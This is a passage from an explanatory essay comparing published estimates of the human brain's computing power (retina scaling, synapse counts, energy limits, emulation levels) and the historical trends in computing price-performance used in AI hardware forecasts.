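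It is also unclear why the ratio should apply to brains. Moravec attributed the ratio in computers to customers deciding whether to spend their next dollar on speed or memory. He suggested that buyers want machines that respond on a human timescale, so computers have come to resemble brains in this respect. But as exceptions he listed video processors, which have many MIPS per megabyte, and time-lapse security cameras, which have few. The ratio depends on the job, so one could expect agreement only to within a factor of ten or a hundred at best.

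### Whether the retina is typical

Sandberg's main objection was that the retina is a poor sample of the brain. It is highly optimised for one job and has a regular, repetitive structure. It also has to be flat, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may have far more computing power for its size. Moravec agreed that the retina was untypical, and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing program to compare it with. He was unsure how this affected his estimate of 10¹⁴. It could be too high, because vision matters so much to survival that evolution may have made the retina unusually efficient, or too low, because the need to stay thin and transparent may have limited the retina's efficiency.

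Retina specialists are similarly divided. Stephen Baccus of Stanford answered "maybe" when asked whether cortical neurons need about as much computing as retinal ones. The interview, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus, January 22, 2020* (2020), was one of those behind Carlsmith's report. Baccus thought a comparison by volume might work. But a cortical neuron can have tens of thousands of inputs, and signals in the cortex loop back between regions, whereas in the retina they flow almost entirely one way. Those loops might make millisecond timing important. The retina also learns less than other circuits, a difference Carlsmith considers especially important.

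Another objection is that the retina does more than Moravec counted. It anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, and suppresses vision while the eye jumps from one point to another. It also adjusts to light levels that vary about a billionfold over a day. Moravec said his approach covered everything "unless the retina provides results no one yet suspects", and neuroscientists have since described many such results. Some take little computation to imitate. Markus Meister of Caltech, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019* (2019), said that a model with three variables gets light adaptation about 80% right and would add little to the computation needed to simulate the retina.

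Moravec himself noted that dividing 10¹⁴ instructions per second among 100 billion neurons gives each neuron only 1,000 instructions per second, which is probably too few to simulate a cell that can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. He replied that his figure was for efficient programs that reproduce the combined work of about a thousand neurons without simulating any of them. He had some reason to expect such programs to be possible, because the human genome holds only a few billion bits, far too few to specify the wiring of 100 billion neurons one by one, so much of the brain must consist of repeated structures. But nobody had written such programs for most of the brain, so the reduction in computation was a conjecture outside the visual system.

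### What later models of the retina found

Baccus and his colleagues have since trained neural networks to predict the signals that ganglion cells, the retina's output cells, send to the brain in response to natural scenes. Their network takes in a patch of 50 by 50 pixels over 40 time steps of 10 milliseconds each. The correlation between its predictions and a cell's responses is 85 to 90% of the correlation between the cell's own responses to repeated showings of the same scene.

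Predicting one ganglion cell's activity for one second takes about 20 billion FLOP, twenty times Moravec's estimate for the entire retina. Nearly all of that computation is in the first stage, which many cells can share, so predicting 2,500 cells would take only 22.4 billion FLOP. At roughly 9 million FLOP/s per cell, a million ganglion cells need about 10¹³ FLOP/s. Carlsmith estimates about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s using a network with a different design. These two retina estimates are 10,000 to 100,000 times Moravec's, and scaling them up by the rules in the table gives between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain.

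Carlsmith treats this as only weak evidence that the brain needs more than 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of the range he reached by a different method. One reason for his caution is that Moravec's figure for the retina is much smaller. If Moravec correctly estimated the computation needed for edge and motion detection, Carlsmith would be somewhat surprised to find that the retina's other functions multiply it by 10,000 or more. The networks reproduce the retina's exact output, which is a stricter task than finding edges, and their size reflects the designers' choices more than any proven need. Object-recognition programs can process ten colour images a second using about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Each image is 224 by 224 pixels and holds about 60 times as many numbers as Baccus's patch. These programs must do some of the retina's work, and they also do much that the retina doesn't. Barak Pearlmutter, another expert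 Carlsmith consulted, expected Moravec's figures for robot vision to be accurate.

The networks also do not yet reproduce everything the retina does. When Baccus spoke to Open Philanthropy, his group had barely tested the model in dim light and had not checked whether it captured how cells fire together. He thought complete models were close and that fairly small networks would probably suffice. E.J. Chichilnisky, also at Stanford, was more cautious in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor E.J. Chichilnisky, January 23, 2020* (2020). His laboratory had recorded some 50 billion spikes from about 500,000 ganglion cells, and he was unsure whether even this was enough. The human retina has about 20 types of ganglion cell, which do very different things.

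Meister was willing to scale up from the retina only to set an upper limit on how hard it would be to simulate a brain. Neurons are noisy, so the brain uses huge numbers of them to represent a quantity that a computer can store once. He expected human-level AI to use methods better suited to silicon and to need less computing than the retina suggests.

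## Other estimates of the brain's computing power

Published estimates of the brain's computing power run from about 10¹² operations per second, a hundredth of Moravec's figure, to 10⁴³ FLOP/s. They differ so much mainly because the lower ones are for doing what the brain does by any method that works, while the higher ones are for simulating the brain itself. The figure of 10⁴³ is for a simulation that tracks individual molecules.

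Carlsmith's 2020 report asks what computing rate would be enough, given the right software, for any intellectual task that a human brain can perform. A much lower rate might also be enough. He compares the problem to that of a builder who wants to make a brick bridge and knows of only one other bridge, made of steel. The builder cannot say how many bricks are "equivalent" to the steel bridge, but studying it may still show how many would be enough. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four kinds of evidence: the brain's mechanisms, brain regions whose work can already be imitated by computer programs, the brain's energy supply, and its internal communication.

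### Counting signals through synapses

Carlsmith takes most seriously the method that models the brain's cells closely enough to reproduce what the brain can do. It begins with the number of spikes that arrive at synapses each second:

10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second

When a spike reaches a synapse, it raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. A program can represent this with one addition, or one FLOP, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Real synapses are more complicated, so the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP per signal for the way its effect builds up and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and at least 10 more for learning. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per signal, which raises the top of the range to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

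The program must also work out when each neuron fires. The brain has at least a thousand synapses for every neuron, but a program may have to check each neuron a thousand times a second or more, whether or not any signal has arrived. The amount of computation this takes depends on how the program models a neuron.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network, updated every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10¹³ |
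| Izhikevich's simplified spiking neuron, every millisecond | 13,000 | About 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley equations for the currents behind a spike, every tenth of a millisecond | 1.2 million | About 10¹⁷ |

These figures fall in the same range, so Carlsmith's overall estimate from this method is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He adds nothing for the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that drift between cells. Some of these signals clearly affect behaviour, but they tend to be slower, rarer or less precisely targeted. In part of the pituitary gland, for example, a nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release one packet of such a chemical.

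The agreement between the parts of this estimate is weaker evidence than it looks, because Carlsmith says he did not analyse them independently. He began with one FLOP per signal and checked what an extra one or two orders of magnitude would cover. The result also depends on counting computation at a synapse only when a signal arrives. A simulation that updated every synapse each millisecond would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update.

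Counting parts can also give an answer that is far too high. Carlsmith applies the method to a V100 chip, as if nobody knew how it worked. The chip has 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and about 10⁹ clock ticks a second. One FLOP per transistor per tick comes to 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times what the chip can perform. Counting the brain's parts may overstate its computing power in the same way. In one analysis, only about ten variables were needed to describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower figures more persuasive than those for higher ones, though he notes that it is easier to show that a rate is sufficient than that it is necessary.

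### Kurzweil's 10¹⁶

Ray Kurzweil used the same multiplication in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), with a much higher firing rate:

10¹¹ neurons × 1,000 connections × 200 signals per second = 2 × 10¹⁶ signals per second

Kurzweil rounded this to 10¹⁶. If a neuron needs five milliseconds to recover between spikes, it can fire at most 200 times a second, so his 200 is a maximum rate rather than an average. At the rates Carlsmith uses, Kurzweil's connections would carry only 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals a second, and his 10¹⁶ could be right only if each signal is worth 100 to 1,000 operations. In 1998 Nick Bostrom had estimated the brain's computing power at 10¹⁷ operations per second, assuming 100 signals per second, 5,000 synapses per neuron and five bits per signal.

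Kurzweil also scaled up from parts of the brain, as Moravec had done, and got lower figures. A program that locates sounds needed 10¹¹ calculations per second to do the work of about a thousandth of the brain, which implies 10¹⁴ for the whole. A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a brain region that helps control movement, needed 10⁸, which implies 10¹⁵. For a simulation detailed enough to reproduce an individual personality, he allowed 1,000 calculations per signal, which gives 10¹⁹ per second.

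### Scaling up from the visual cortex

Besides the retina, Carlsmith considered the visual cortex, the region that processes signals from the eyes. He compared it with EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people do. His middle estimate runs as follows:

10⁹ FLOP per image × 10 images per second = 10¹⁰ FLOP/s

10¹⁰ × 100, to make the network as good as human vision = 10¹² FLOP/s

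10¹² ÷ 0.0001 to 0.001, the share of the brain doing this job = 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

The factor of 100 accounts for the network taking in smaller images than the eye does, recognizing fewer categories and performing poorly on unfamiliar kinds of photograph. The share of the brain is based on the assumptions that the visual cortex holds 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons and devotes 1% of its capacity to this kind of recognition. With other guesses, Carlsmith gets anything from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

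Carlsmith calls the two crucial inputs "very made-up", and one of them may not have a true value, because the visual cortex does much besides naming objects. In mice, the same cells that respond to pictures also reflect how the animal is moving. He compares the problem to asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" He still takes the result as weak evidence that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ is not much too low. An estimate well above 10¹⁷ would require assuming that recognising objects takes up a tiny part of the visual cortex or that the network is more than a thousand times too small. The first assumption fits poorly with how well such networks predict the responses of cells there.

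### The energy limit

Physics offers a possible ceiling. Landauer's principle gives the least energy that a computer must release as heat when it erases one bit, which at body temperature is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second:

20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits erased per second

An ordinary FLOP turns two numbers into one and so erases at least one number's worth of bits. With 8-bit numbers, the brain's energy would be enough for about 10²¹ FLOP/s. Today's digital circuits also erase about 500 bits at intermediate steps in each 8-bit multiplication, which lowers the figure to 10¹⁹.

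This limit is not strict, because the brain need not work by ordinary FLOP, and a computation can in principle avoid erasing bits if it keeps enough information to run backwards. Most of the experts Carlsmith asked doubted that brains gain much this way, and their best reasons concern how the brain actually works. A spike transmits about one bit but uses at least ten billion times the minimum energy for erasing one. The brain also consumes at most about 2 × 10²⁰ molecules a second of ATP, the chemical that supplies cells with energy. The computer scientist Paul Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten of these molecules to do the work of one FLOP, which would cap its needs at 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Such arguments rule out the most extreme estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain's performance, but they don't show whether the figure is nearer 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁸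 FLOP/s.

### Communication between neurons

AI Impacts estimated the brain's computing power from the traffic between its cells. It used a measure called traversed edges per second, or TEPS, which engineers use to test how well supercomputers move data. The computer searches a large random network of points joined by lines, and its score is the number of lines it follows each second. AI Impacts treated neurons as the points, synapses as the lines, and each spike that reaches a synapse as one line followed. That gave the brain 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. Eight leading supercomputers performed about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS, so the brain's equivalent would be roughly

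1.8 × 10¹³ × 600 ≈ 10¹⁶ FLOP/s at the low end

6.4 × 10¹⁴ × 500 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s at the high end

The brain's score in TEPS is the number of synapses multiplied by the firing rate, the same quantity that Carlsmith started from. The estimate is higher because AI Impacts effectively counts each signal as 500 to 600 FLOP, while the simplest model counts it as one. That ratio comes from the eight supercomputers, whose builders chose how much to spend on arithmetic and how much on wiring. Carlsmith reports that the ratio has changed over time, and there is no obvious reason why evolution should have produced the same one in the brain.

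Christiano made a similar comparison with a single V100 chip and got a much lower figure. He estimated that nearby neurons exchange about 10¹¹ bytes per second and distant ones about 10⁹. The chip exchanges 10¹² bytes per second with its own memory and 3 × 10¹¹ with other chips. If the brain compares no better with the chip in arithmetic than in communication, 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less should match it. Carlsmith had not checked either estimate closely and gave them little weight. Both measure communication, yet they differ by at least a factor of 100, which supports his caution.

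### Carlsmith's conclusion

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at less than 10%. These are the personal judgements of someone trained in philosophy, and the first still allows a nearly 50% chance that 10¹⁵ is too little. He warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards lower figures, and that neuroscientists have no consensus on how much computing power is needed.

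Much of the disagreement among experts may come from their starting assumptions. Some start with a simple model that has worked somewhere and ask for evidence that the brain needs anything more, while others start with the full complexity of a cell and ask for evidence that any of it can safely be left out. Neither side can easily provide the evidence the other wants, because so little is known about what most of the brain's circuits do.

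### Copying the brain in detail

In 2008 Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute published a roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom for whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain and running a copy of it on a computer. The builders of an emulation would need to know how the brain's parts behave and connect, but not why the whole arrangement produces thought. Without that understanding, they would have to include every detail that might matter, which would take more computing power.

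The roadmap's estimates therefore depend on the level of detail. Each level in the table includes everything in the one above it.

| Level | What the simulation adds | FLOP/s | Storage, in terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population model | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons, and their connections | 10¹⁵ | 50 |
| Spiking neural network | When each neuron fires, and the changing state of its synapses | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
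| Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents, ion concentrations and the channels that let ions through, in many small compartments of each cell | 10²² | 10,000 |
| Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and of the chemicals involved in metabolism, in each compartment | 10²⁵ | 1 million |

At a workshop held to prepare the roadmap, participants in an informal poll roughly agreed that emulation would need a level of detail somewhere between the spiking and metabolome levels. Even among these people, who already took the project seriously, that leaves a range in the required FLOP/s of a factor of ten million. Two participants thought that even finer detail, down to the arrangement of proteins, might be necessary at first, but they expected later emulations to need less once experiments had shown what could be left out.

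Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for spiking networks is higher than Carlsmith's range, although his range also covers models of spiking neurons. The difference arises mostly because they count operations at every synapse a thousand times a second. Carlsmith points out that their inputs of 10¹⁵ synapses, 10 FLOP and 1,000 steps per second multiply to 10¹⁹, ten times the figure they report.

One simulation described in the roadmap allows a rough check on its estimate of 10²² FLOP/s for the electrophysiology level. It modelled 22 million neurons, each divided into six compartments, and 11 billion synapses on an IBM supercomputer with a nominal speed of 1.15 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. One second of brain activity took 5,942 seconds to compute. Running it in real time would therefore have taken about 6 million FLOP/s per synapse, or between 6 × 10²⁰ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for a whole brain. This is a little below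 the roadmap's estimate, as one would expect with only six compartments per neuron.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) finds that neuroscientists have since made substantial advances in recording brain activity, mapping brain structure and running emulations. It defines an emulation as a model that matches a brain's internal dynamics "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". The definition does not specify that level, and the choice of level accounts for the difference between the estimates of 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵.

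### How complicated a single neuron is

In the simplest models, a neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total is high enough. Real neurons receive most of their inputs on branches called dendrites. Inputs that arrive close together on a branch can reinforce one another, and a branch can produce spikes of its own. In one set of recordings in live animals, dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as the cell body.

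In 2020, David Beniaguev and colleagues tried to measure this complexity. They fed random inputs to a detailed computer model of one type of large neuron in the cortex, then trained artificial neural networks to predict the model's output to the nearest millisecond. A good match required a network with seven layers. When they removed the effect of NMDA receptors, a much smaller network with a single hidden layer was enough. The difficulty therefore came largely from these receptors, whose response to incoming signals depends on the voltage already present.

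Carlsmith calculated how much computation the seven-layer network needs. For each millisecond of activity, the first layer performs 1,278 × 35 × 128, or 5.7 million, multiply-and-add operations, and the other six layers perform 3.4 million in total. The sum is about 10 million per millisecond, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s counting multiplications and additions separately. Running one such network for each of 10¹¹ neurons would take 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, two million times the rate that Carlsmith considers probably enough.

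There are good reasons to doubt that the brain needs this much computation. Beniaguev's team describe the size of their network as an upper bound and think a smaller one may exist. The network also had to reproduce the exact voltage and timing of each spike, and the brain may not need that precision. The brain's energy supply is another reason for doubt, because at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s the brain would have to get the equivalent of ten FLOP from every molecule of ATP, a hundred times more than Christiano thought possible. Simulating a system can also take far more computation than the system itself performs, just as predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer even though the hurricane can't do a supercomputer's work.

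Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and now head of Anthropic, argued that the shape of dendrites limits how much computation they can add. A neuron with 1,000 inputs needs 1,000 additions and one further operation that decides its response, for which Carlsmith allows 10 FLOP, making 1,010 FLOP in total. If ten branches each process 100 inputs in the same way before passing on a result, the total rises only to 1,120. Because the branches form a tree, there can be no more branching points than inputs, so even the most elaborate neuron would need only about ten times as many FLOP as the simple one.

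This argument holds if the program processes every input at every step. If it does arithmetic only when a spike arrives, most inputs need no computation most of the time, but the branches may still need updating every millisecond. A hundred branches could then multiply the computation by a hundred. The neuroscientist Eric Jonas thought active dendrites might conceivably add one to five orders of magnitude, whereas several other experts expected a few branches per neuron to be enough.

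As a direct test, Beniaguev's team proposed teaching a living neuron a task that their network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the high estimates. Christiano was very sceptical that one neuron could learn such a task. A practical obstacle in 2020 was that nobody could stimulate or record from all of a neuron's synapses at once.

### Memory and data movement

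Carlsmith assumes that memory and communication never slow the arithmetic, so he warns that his figures cannot show which actual computers could match a brain. The V100 illustrates how much this assumption matters. It can perform 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, but it can read only about 10¹² bytes per second from its memory, which holds about 3 × 10¹⁰ bytes. The table applies the V100's figures to the simplest model of the brain, assuming Moravec's one byte per synapse.

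| Requirement | Amount | V100 chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| One FLOP per signal | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1 to 10 |
| One byte read per signal | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ bytes per second | 10 to 1,000 |
| One byte stored per synapse | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ bytes | About 3,000 to 30,000 |

A machine with enough chips to store the synapses would have thousands of times more arithmetic capacity than this model uses. The mismatch would be worse at the roadmap's figure of eight bytes per synapse, four of which record where the connection leads. The brain avoids much of this mismatch because its synapses both store memories and process signals, whereas a conventional computer must keep moving data between memory and processor.

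Communication between processors causes delays as well. The IBM simulation scaled almost in proportion to the number of processors up to 4,096, but with 8,192 it lost 23% to overhead. Another team simulated 8 million simple neurons at a tenth of real speed, partly by bundling all the spikes one processor had to send to another into a single message.

These limits apply most clearly to machines that copy the brain synapse by synapse. For such a machine, a budget that buys enough FLOP/s on hardware like the V100 may buy less than a thousandth of the memory it needs. A program that did the brain's work in some other way might need far less storage and fewer FLOP.

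### The estimates compared

Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil counted instructions or other operations, which convert only roughly to FLOP/s.

| Author | Year | Method | Operations or FLOP per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1998 | Retina, scaled up by volume | 10¹⁴ |
| Bostrom | 1998 | Signals through synapses, at 100 per second | 10¹⁷ |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Signals through synapses, at 200 per second | 10¹⁶ |
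| Kurzweil | 2005 | Simulation of an individual personality | 10¹⁹ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | Emulation as a spiking neural network | 10¹⁸ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | Emulation with electrophysiology | 10²² |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | Emulation with metabolism | 10²⁵ |
| AI Impacts | 2015 | Communication, compared with supercomputers | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Christiano | 2020 | Communication, compared with one V100 | 10¹⁴ or less |
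| Beniaguev and colleagues, scaled up by Carlsmith | 2020 | A deep network for every neuron | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Carlsmith | 2020 | Mechanisms of cells and synapses | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Carlsmith | 2020 | Visual cortex, compared with image recognition | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Carlsmith | 2020 | Energy limit | At most 10¹⁹ to 7 × 10²¹ |
| Carlsmith | 2020 | Overall judgement | 10¹⁵ more likely than not enough |

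## How fast computing gets cheaper

The crossing formula also uses p, the computing rate that a dollar buys now, and D, the time that rate takes to double. Forecasters know both far better than they know R, because machines have prices and engineers can test their speed. But measured doubling times since 1945 have ranged from under one year to about twenty years, depending on the decade, the kind of chip and the test.

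### Building a price-performance curve

To draw the curve, a researcher picks a set of machines, measures how fast each one computes, converts their prices to the dollars of a single year, and plots computing rate per dollar against date. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up multiplies the rate by ten, steady doubling makes a straight line. If the line rises by s orders of magnitude a year, the doubling time is

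D = log₁₀(2) / s ≈ 0.301 / s

A line that climbs a tenth of an order of magnitude a year therefore means doubling about every three years.

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, collected 253 devices, from the abacus to personal computers of 2006. Speed was the hardest thing to measure, because no single test suits them all. An adding machine can't run a weather simulation, and adding up a ledger barely exercises a modern computer. Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, therefore chained several tests together. He used addition times for the oldest devices, then formulas that combine arithmetic speed with memory, then suites of real programs. One of the formulas is Moravec's:

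power = (6 + log₂(memory) + word length / 2) / ((7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8)

The measure divides the information handled in one operation by the average time per operation for a machine that does seven additions for every multiplication. Nordhaus set the scale so that one unit is the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds.

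Errors could build up along such a chain. As a check, a colleague had a Dell computer do 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. Moravec's formula, applied to the results, rated the computer 4.7 × 10¹¹ times as powerful as a person with a pencil, and the chained index gave 4.1 × 10¹¹. The two figures are very close, but the check covers only arithmetic. The index agrees less well with suites of everyday programs. Between 1992 and 2002, performance per dollar doubled about every 13 months on Nordhaus's index and about every 16 months on a test designed for personal computers.

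The adjustment for inflation has to use general prices, because an index of computer prices would cancel out the fall the curve is meant to show. Nordhaus used the price index for the whole economy. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* uses consumer prices, on the grounds that they show what else the money could have bought.

### Moore's law

Moore's law is about the number of components on a chip, though people often use the name for the price curve. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip, the tiny switches that make up its circuits, would double every year. Flamm (2021) reports in *Measuring Moore's Law* that a decade later Moore changed this to every two years. The popular figure of 18 months came from memory chips, whose capacity quadrupled every three years.

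Flamm connects the count to money with a simple identity:

cost per transistor = cost of processing a unit area of silicon × area per transistor

Each new generation of manufacturing equipment could print lines 30% narrower than the last, so a transistor took up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The cost of processing a given area rose only slowly over the long run, because manufacturers periodically moved to larger wafers, the silicon discs from which they cut chips. The cost of a transistor therefore roughly halved with each generation. That is a fall of 21% a year if generations come every three years, and almost 30% if they come every two.

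Computing per dollar can grow faster or slower than Moore's law implies. For several decades, smaller transistors also switched faster, and Nordhaus found that computer performance grew 18% a year faster than Moore's law implied from 1982 to 2001. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) found that performance on the tests it used grew more slowly than Moore's law throughout the period from 1998 to 2023.

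### The curve from 1900 to the 1990s

Moravec's 1998 chart shows how many MIPS $1,000 bought from 1900 onwards. By his account, mechanical and electromechanical calculators raised the speed of calculation a thousandfold by 1940, doubling it every four years. From 1940 to 1980 the computing available at a given cost grew a millionfold, doubling every two years. The doubling time then fell to 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s. Moravec thought, based on the chart, that doubling times might shorten further, and he expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS, his estimate for the brain, before 2030.

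Nordhaus's data do not support the first part of this claim. He found that the best machines before the Second World War were only 10 to 100 times as fast as hand calculation, and that the typical device of 1900 to 1939 made computing about five times cheaper than doing it by hand. He had reasonably reliable prices and speeds for only 12 devices from this period, but the change afterwards is too large to be an error in the records. A statistical test put the break in the trend at 1944.

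Nordhaus let the slope of his line change every ten years. Converted from his growth rates, the doubling times are:

| Period | Doubling time of computing per dollar |
|---|---|
| Before 1945 | No detectable growth |
| 1945–1955 | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 years |

The last two rows match what Moravec said about the 1990s, but the table doesn't show steady acceleration. Progress slowed for thirty years and then tripled in speed. Nordhaus could not explain the slow period.

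The long series share data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) notes that much of an earlier version of Nordhaus's series came from Moravec's *Mind Children*. Three analyses it reviews found that MIPS per dollar had grown tenfold every 5 to 5.6 years since the 1940s (doubling about every 1.5 to 1.7 years). Sandberg and Bostrom, using a different dataset, found that FLOP/s per dollar took 7.7 years to grow tenfold (doubling about every 2.3 years). If hardware falls short by a factor of a million, the choice of unit changes the wait from about 30 years to 46.

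### Kurzweil's accelerating curve

Kurzweil took the shortening of the doubling time to be a law. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book, he fitted this formula to twentieth-century machines, where S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys:

S = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The exponent in the formula itself grows exponentially, whereas in ordinary exponential growth it rises by the same amount each year. The formula's doubling time therefore shrinks, from about 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 in 1950, 1.2 in 2000 and 0.9 in 2023, the year in which Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

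His explanation starts from knowledge of how to build computers, W. He assumed that computing power is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to computing power, because engineers use computers to design better ones. Those two assumptions give ordinary exponential growth. To get acceleration, he multiplied the rate by the resources devoted to computing, N, which he took to be growing exponentially as well:

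dW/dt = constant × N × W

The percentage growth rate of W is then proportional to N, so an industry twice as large should improve its products twice as fast. That step is the only source of the acceleration, and Kurzweil gave no separate evidence for it. Since 2005 the computer industry has grown a great deal, but the doubling time has become longer.

*Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* (2023) defends Kurzweil's curve. It argues that a short run of data covers only one technology, which starts slowly, speeds up and flattens out before another replaces it. An analyst who looks only at graphics chips would therefore miss the larger trend. The post adds a $270 graphics card from 2023 to Kurzweil's chart and finds that the trend still holds.

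But the hardware falls well short of Kurzweil's formula, which called for 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per $1,000. That card provides 8 × 10¹³, and the best chip the post lists, Nvidia's H100, provides 1.3 × 10¹⁴, about one-eightieth of the forecast. One commenter pointed out that the H100 figure also appears to rely on a shortcut that works only when half the numbers in a calculation are zero. Without that shortcut, the gap doubles. *Halfway to the Singularity* likewise puts the shortfall at two orders of magnitude, using Kurzweil's own later data. If computing per dollar doubles every two years, that shortfall amounts to 13 years of progress, though it is easy to overlook on a chart that covers some twenty orders of magnitude.

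### Why the pace of the 1990s did not last

Part of the speed-up came from shorter gaps between generations of chip manufacturing. Until the mid-1990s, a new generation arrived about every three years. SEMATECH, an American research consortium, then sponsored a road map that set out what the makers of lenses, chemicals and factory equipment would all need to have ready and when, and generations began to arrive every two years. Flamm dates the end of the two-year cycle to 2014. The change sped the industry up once, but nothing about it would have kept shortening the cycle, to one year and then to six months.

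Chip designers also lost the benefit of Dennard scaling, the rule that a chip's power consumption depended on its area, however many transistors it held. As transistors shrank, designers had been able to double their number and run them faster without producing more heat. Coyle and Hampton date the end of Dennard scaling to around 2004. Clock speeds stalled soon afterwards because chips could not get rid of the extra heat, and manufacturers started putting several processors, called cores, on each chip.

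Extra cores let a chip do divisible work faster, but they don't speed up work that must be done in sequence. Coyle and Hampton estimate that a dollar's worth of ordinary processor completed over 400 times as much divisible work in 2022 as in 2000, but finished a single task only 15 to 22 times as fast.

The table gives their results as doubling times. Their own tables list growth rates as base-10 logarithms labelled as percentages, so "1.4%" means growth of about 3.3% a year. CPUs are the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. GPUs (graphics processing units) do many calculations at once and became the standard hardware for AI.

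| Type of chip | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPUs | 1.5 years | 3.4 years | 21 years |
| GPUs | No data | 2.1 years (from 2006) | 3.7 years |

The figure of 21 years is an average across four benchmarks. Computing became more expensive after 2015 on one of them, and excluding that benchmark lowers the average to just under eight years.

Prices can also fall because sellers accept smaller profits, which cannot go on for long. In *Why Are Semiconductor Price Indexes Falling So Fast?*, Aizcorbe estimated that Intel's quality-adjusted prices fell by an average of 24% a quarter between 1993 and 1999. Shrinking margins accounted for about 6 of those percentage points, so most of the fall was real improvement. In *Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress*, Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel (2006) also found that both margins and technology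 had contributed to the rapid price falls of the late 1990s. They thought technological progress had not slowed after 2001, even though costs were falling more slowly.

Economists then disagreed about whether the later slowdown was real. *Breaking Moore's Law Does Not Compute* cites official statistics showing that prices of personal computer chips fell by 48% a year from 2000 to 2004 but only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013, while engineering measures showed no slowdown. A price index by Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), which adjusted differently for quality, fell faster than the official one from 2004 to 2009. Flamm examined the claim that Intel's prices had kept falling at the old rate and concluded that it probably resulted from leaving relevant chip features out of the statistical model. Coyle and Hampton's results suggest that both sides were partly right, because up to 2015 computing got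 cheaper much faster than official figures showed but much more slowly than it had before 2005.

### Epoch AI's studies of 2022 and 2023

AI forecasts depend on how fast AI chips improve, and estimates of this have varied widely. When Epoch AI reviewed earlier work in 2022, it found estimates that GPU speed per dollar doubled every 1.5 to 4.4 years. Its own study combined two datasets covering 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, and measured their speed with 32-bit numbers. FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. The doubling time was 2.07 years for the 26 GPUs that AI researchers had commonly used, but Epoch AI suspected that part of the difference came from laboratories choosing better chips over time. It was 2.95 years for the best-value GPU available each month. Epoch AI concluded that 2.5 years was about right and that anything below two years was implausible.

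Coyle and Hampton used GPU data from Epoch AI and let the slope of the trend change in 2015. They estimated a doubling time of 2.1 years before that date and 3.7 years after it, a slowdown that a single straight line would hide.

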